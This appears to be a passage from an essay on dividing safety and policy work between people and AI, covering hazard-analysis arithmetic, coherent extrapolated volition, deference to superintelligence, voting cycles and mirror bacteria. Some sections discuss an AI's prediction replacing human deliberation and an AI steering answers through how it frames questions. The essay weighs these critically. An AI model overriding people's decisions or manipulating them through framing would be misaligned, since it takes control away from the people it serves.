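With Siddique's example values, *ρ* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, the result falls from 88 percent to about 80.

The same numbers show why agreement can mislead a regulator. When the engineer works separately, about 42 of the 70 hazards on the engineer's list (60 percent) also appear on the AI's. When the engineer starts from the AI's draft, 60 of the 63 hazards on the final list (95 percent) do. The second analysis is worse despite the much higher agreement.

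### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares these two arrangements with two others. In one, people do all the safety reasoning and the AI only formats documents and looks up standards. In the other, a person makes a complete list first and then asks the AI what is missing. The table applies Siddique's formulas and example values to the same engineer and AI system.

| Arrangement | Hazards found out of 100 |
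|---|---|
| The engineer works alone | 70 |
| The AI drafts and the engineer reviews | 63 |
| Both work separately and combine their lists | 88, or 80 with shared blind spots |
| The AI handles only the paperwork | 69 |
| The engineer lists hazards and the AI looks for gaps | 79 |

The paperwork arrangement loses one hazard because someone will occasionally mistake a safety judgment for paperwork. When the engineer goes first, the AI could find 18 of the 30 hazards that the engineer missed. Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's list narrows the AI's search by 30 percent, which leaves about 13 of those 18. He also assumes that the engineer accepts 70 percent of the 13, or about nine. This arrangement looks worthwhile for a small firm because it needs no separate step to reconcile two full analyses.

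None of the four values behind the 63 comes from measurements of safety engineers. Siddique calls them illustrative and asks for experiments to measure them. The experiments Siddique cites mainly show that the effect exists. In one, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants realistic tasks that did not involve looking for hazards, and AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's ability.

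The value for attention matters most, and it is probably too pessimistic. It implies that an engineer who spends 30 percent of the usual effort on searching finds 30 percent as many new hazards, although the first hour of a search usually turns up more than the tenth. With milder values of 0.9 for framing, confidence and time and 0.6 for attention, the engineer and the draft together find 72 hazards, slightly more than the engineer alone. So it is uncertain whether reading the draft first is worse than having no AI. The advantage of working separately is more robust, because it remains as long as reading the draft harms the search at all.

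Siddique's headline comparison also exaggerates that advantage. It compares an AI-first arrangement with one human reviewer, at 68 percent, to independent analysis with three people, at 88 percent. With three reviewers, the AI-first formula gives 73 percent, so about a quarter of the gap comes from the extra people.

Heidari and Mohseni likewise advise researchers to form their own interpretation of a result before asking an AI for alternatives. They present this as good practice rather than a rule, because outside supervised settings nobody can observe which came first. A regulator could partly enforce this order by requiring manufacturers to file a hazard list written by people before the AI analysis starts. Siddique would have safety assessors ask how people and AI divided each part of the work, since two hazard tables can look identical even if one came from a thorough search and the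 other from a quick edit.

### Acting on a prediction

Suppose a regulator has taken all these precautions, and an AI system still predicts perfectly what people would conclude after full deliberation. The regulator could then use the prediction instead of having people deliberate.

One argument for doing so starts from an example in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has followed Fred's instruction without giving him what he wanted.

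Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed that a superintelligent AI should treat humanity somewhat as a good helper would treat Fred. It would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we would like to be, and had developed further together. He called this humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, taking into account how strong and clear those wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The AI would leave options open where the outcome depends on choices that people have not yet made. If people's extrapolated wish was to have no such AI, it would replace itself with something else or shut down.

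In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach *indirect normativity*. People would specify how to find the right values and leave much of the finding to the AI, because "we may not know what we truly want". According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, Bostrom also suggested that people should defer to a superintelligence's beliefs whenever feasible, because those beliefs are more likely to be true than their own. Such deference goes further than predicting human conclusions, because the AI might know that people would reach the wrong one. Bostrom had already argued in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence* that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well.

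The argument has practical force because delay can do harm. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that a six-month public inquiry would approve a drug that prevents 10,000 deaths a year. Holding the inquiry first would lead to the same decision, but about 5,000 people would die in the meantime whom the drug would have saved, so anyone who insists on the inquiry has to explain what else it achieves.

### Predicting an election

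Heidari and Mohseni answer that an inquiry does more than discover what people already value. People form their values partly by deliberating with one another, and a decision gets its authority from that process. They compare this process to an election, where announcing an AI's prediction of the winner would not replace the vote, even if the AI could predict the winner with certainty.

They do welcome AI systems that collect people's preferences and propose research priorities. They also concede that scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, and that human judgment can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. Because full deliberation takes a lot of resources, they would reserve it for important decisions, as legislatures do.

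The election analogy fits some parts of the refrigerant decision better than others. Whether a seal lasts fifteen years doesn't depend on what people conclude in the way an election result depends on votes. Even a perfect prediction of the chemists' conclusion would include their mistakes, so a regulator would rather have a prediction about the seals. Whether hospital patients should bear a small risk to lower everyone's electricity bills is much more like an election, because different groups would win and lose, and no measurement settles how much each should give up.

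People sometimes accept a prediction in place of a decision. A surgeon acts on what an unconscious patient would probably want, but asks a patient who is awake, even when the answer seems obvious. This suggests that a prediction can replace a decision when asking would take too long, provided people can reverse the result later. They could not do that with a refrigerant that has already leaked, but they could with the drug. A government could approve it at once, hold the inquiry anyway, and withdraw the drug if the inquiry rejected it. That would save most of the 5,000 lives and leave the final decision with people.

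Yudkowsky was also cautious about one person extrapolating another's wishes. He thought a helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protested. He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions, partly because people extrapolate unreliably and have a strong tendency to interfere in others' lives for their own good. But a regulator who used an AI prediction to overrule a town's objections to the refrigerant would be acting much like that politician.

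Another, simpler remedy in Fred's case is to tell him where the diamond is. If an AI system predicts that people would reject the blend once they knew some fact about its ageing, it can tell them that fact. Chemists can then test it, and the public can decide sooner. People need the prediction only when the AI can't explain its reasons, which is also when they are least able to check it.

### When deliberation has no single result

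Even a perfect predictor can't give a single answer about what people would conclude if their conclusions depend on how they deliberate. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would do the same to her. Carlsmith asks whether her idealized self has read the book. If so, her true values are selfish, and if not, someone has to explain why her ideal education leaves it out. The order of reading may matter too, since someone who reads the novel early may respond differently to later books.

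Voting shows the problem without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a citizens' assembly has three equal groups, who rank three policies for the new refrigerant as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Allow it everywhere | Allow it only in homes | Ban it |
| B | Allow it only in homes | Ban it | Allow it everywhere |
| C | Ban it | Allow it everywhere | Allow it only in homes |

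Group C prefers a ban, but thinks that if households have to accept the risk, everyone should share it. If the assembly first compares the two ways of allowing the refrigerant, "everywhere" beats "only in homes" with the votes of A and C, then loses to a ban, which B and C prefer. If it first compares "only in homes" with a ban, "only in homes" wins, then loses to "everywhere". If it first compares a ban with "everywhere", the ban wins, then loses to "only in homes". The policy left out of the first vote always wins. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

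An AI could predict all of these votes correctly and still be unable to predict the assembly's conclusion until somebody had chosen the agenda. Real assemblies have the same weakness, so this is no reason to think they decide better. But whoever sets the agenda has power over the outcome, and members of a real assembly can see who that is and object. In a prediction, the agenda may be a setting that nobody outside the AI company knows about.

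Carlsmith finds no neutral way to choose the best procedure. If people choose it by their present attitudes, they may be conflicted or mistaken about procedures too. If they leave the choice to their idealized selves, they must already know which idealization to use. A group would have the same problem if it tried to choose the best voting system by voting under that system. Carlsmith also does not think that a forecast settles what a person should value, since the altruist can know for certain that the novel would convert her and still refuse to read it.

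This is a serious problem for the idea that one hidden answer is waiting for an AI to find it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects that view of AI's task as not very useful, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a coherent endpoint. But Carlsmith also says that different idealized versions of a person might agree about a good deal. An AI system could look for such agreement by predicting the result under a hundred different agendas and orders of argument. If 97 led to a ban, the regulator would have a fairly reliable result. If the results split evenly, the regulator would know that people still had a choice to make. Yudkowsky's rule about leaving options open is meant for cases like such even splits.

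A predicted deliberation could also be better than a real one. Members of a real assembly get tired, defer to confident speakers and run out of time, and an AI could predict what they would have concluded without these problems. But nobody could check that prediction. If the AI predicts that a well-informed, patient assembly would approve the blend and a real assembly rejects it, either the AI is wrong or the real assembly fell short of the ideal, and the vote doesn't show which. An AI can earn a perfect record only by predicting deliberations that take place, and that record would be weaker evidence that it can predict ideal ones.

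### Whether an AI would reason as people would

Carlsmith returned to the subject in January 2026 in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he asks whether AI systems will extend human concepts to new situations in ways that people would endorse on reflection. He separates the *capability* to reason this way from the *disposition* to do so. He expects advanced AI systems to eventually have the capability, since a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at this. But a system might understand how people would extend an idea such as honesty and still extend it differently.

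Carlsmith suspects that some philosophy, especially ethics, has no objectively correct method. People who ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments may want an answer that extends their moral practices the way they would extend them, even if another way would be equally consistent. This makes training difficult because researchers can check an AI system's forecasts against later events, but they have no such results for ethics. Carlsmith also recognizes that different people may reason differently on reflection, so someone has to decide whose reasoning the AI should follow.

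Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic. Philosophy needs no experiments, so AI could make progress quickly. Superintelligent systems might also find ways to produce good AI philosophers, and whatever lets people know things about philosophy can probably be copied in AI. These seem to be better reasons to expect that AI will be able to do philosophy well than that it will be disposed to.

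Asking people does not always solve the problem. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that can predict how people's answer to a question will change with the way it presents the question. The system then influences the decision however it asks. The engineer with the hazard list has the same problem, except that here the AI can predict the effect of its draft. A regulator could reduce the influence by giving several groups different presentations of the same facts and comparing their answers, as long as people can understand the facts.

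Carlsmith does not conclude that AI must get all of philosophy right before people can use it safely. Many mistakes can be corrected, and it takes no subtle reasoning to see that lying or escaping human control is unacceptable. He would focus on AI systems that follow instructions and strengthen the ways a civilization works things out, and would not build systems that people trust to reflect without limit and then act on the results.

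### Mirror life

In December 2024, a group of scientists, some of whom had tried to build mirror bacteria, published advice against building them. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, and life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. None exists yet, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

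According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group had more than 30 members from ten countries. They included two Nobel laureates and recipients of a $3 million grant awarded in 2019 by the US National Science Foundation. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that one of the authors, Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells but came to fear that mirror bacteria could cause deaths and irreversible ecological damage. IFLScience quotes the authors as saying they were "initially skeptical" of major risks but had become "deeply concerned".

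They advised against creating mirror bacteria, or doing research aimed at creating them, unless evidence emerges that the dangers are not extraordinary. The J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a genomics research institute, hosts the summary *Risks of mirror bacteria*, which recommends continuing work on individual mirror molecules. These molecules could be useful in medicine, and making them does not directly enable anyone to make a mirror organism.

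To reach the same advice, an AI system would have had to reason about an organism that nobody had seen, with no accident records and no safe way to build the organism and test it. The relevant knowledge was spread across immunology, plant disease, ecology and other fields, and an AI system trained on the literature of all of them might have an advantage over any single expert. It would also have had to take into account that most of the medical benefits were available without the organism, and that stopping would sacrifice relatively little while the technology was at least a decade away.

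Those are mostly questions of fact, but the advice also depends on who has the burden of proof. The authors put it on anyone who wants to build mirror bacteria. If research could instead continue until somebody proved it dangerous, the same uncertain evidence would support the opposite advice. An AI doing this analysis would have had to choose between these rules, or ask people to choose. It would also have had to decide how much scientific knowledge is worth giving up to avoid an irreversible harm of unknown probability.

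As with CFCs, an AI system that matched expert opinion in 2019 would probably have supported the work. A system that could predict what the same experts would conclude after studying the risks might have warned them five years earlier. This is a strong argument for Yudkowsky's distinction between what people want now and what they would want if they knew more.

The public process still added something a prediction could not, because people with the skills to work on mirror bacteria examined the arguments and turned against the project. An AI report might have persuaded them too, but other scientists have more reason to take the warning seriously when it comes from people who had a stake in the research.

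Publication also let others argue about the details. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes wide agreement that mirror life should not be created, but continuing difficulty over where to draw the line. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists are pressing for a ban or at least heavy restrictions. Drawing the line early would protect people better but stop more useful work on mirror molecules. Both the researchers whose work it would stop and the people it would protect can join the debate.

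But no one elected the few dozen scientists who chose to take part, and their agreement does not prove that mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as they fear. They acknowledged the need for wider participation, and JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) invites policymakers and others into the conversation. They have since worked with institutions around the world and a new nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Some of them argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough and that governments need to turn it into lasting policy, because a determined person might build the organism once the technology exists. An AI system could help legislators compare possible rules, and might even predict which one they would pass, but laboratories would not have to obey that rule until the legislators had passed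 it.
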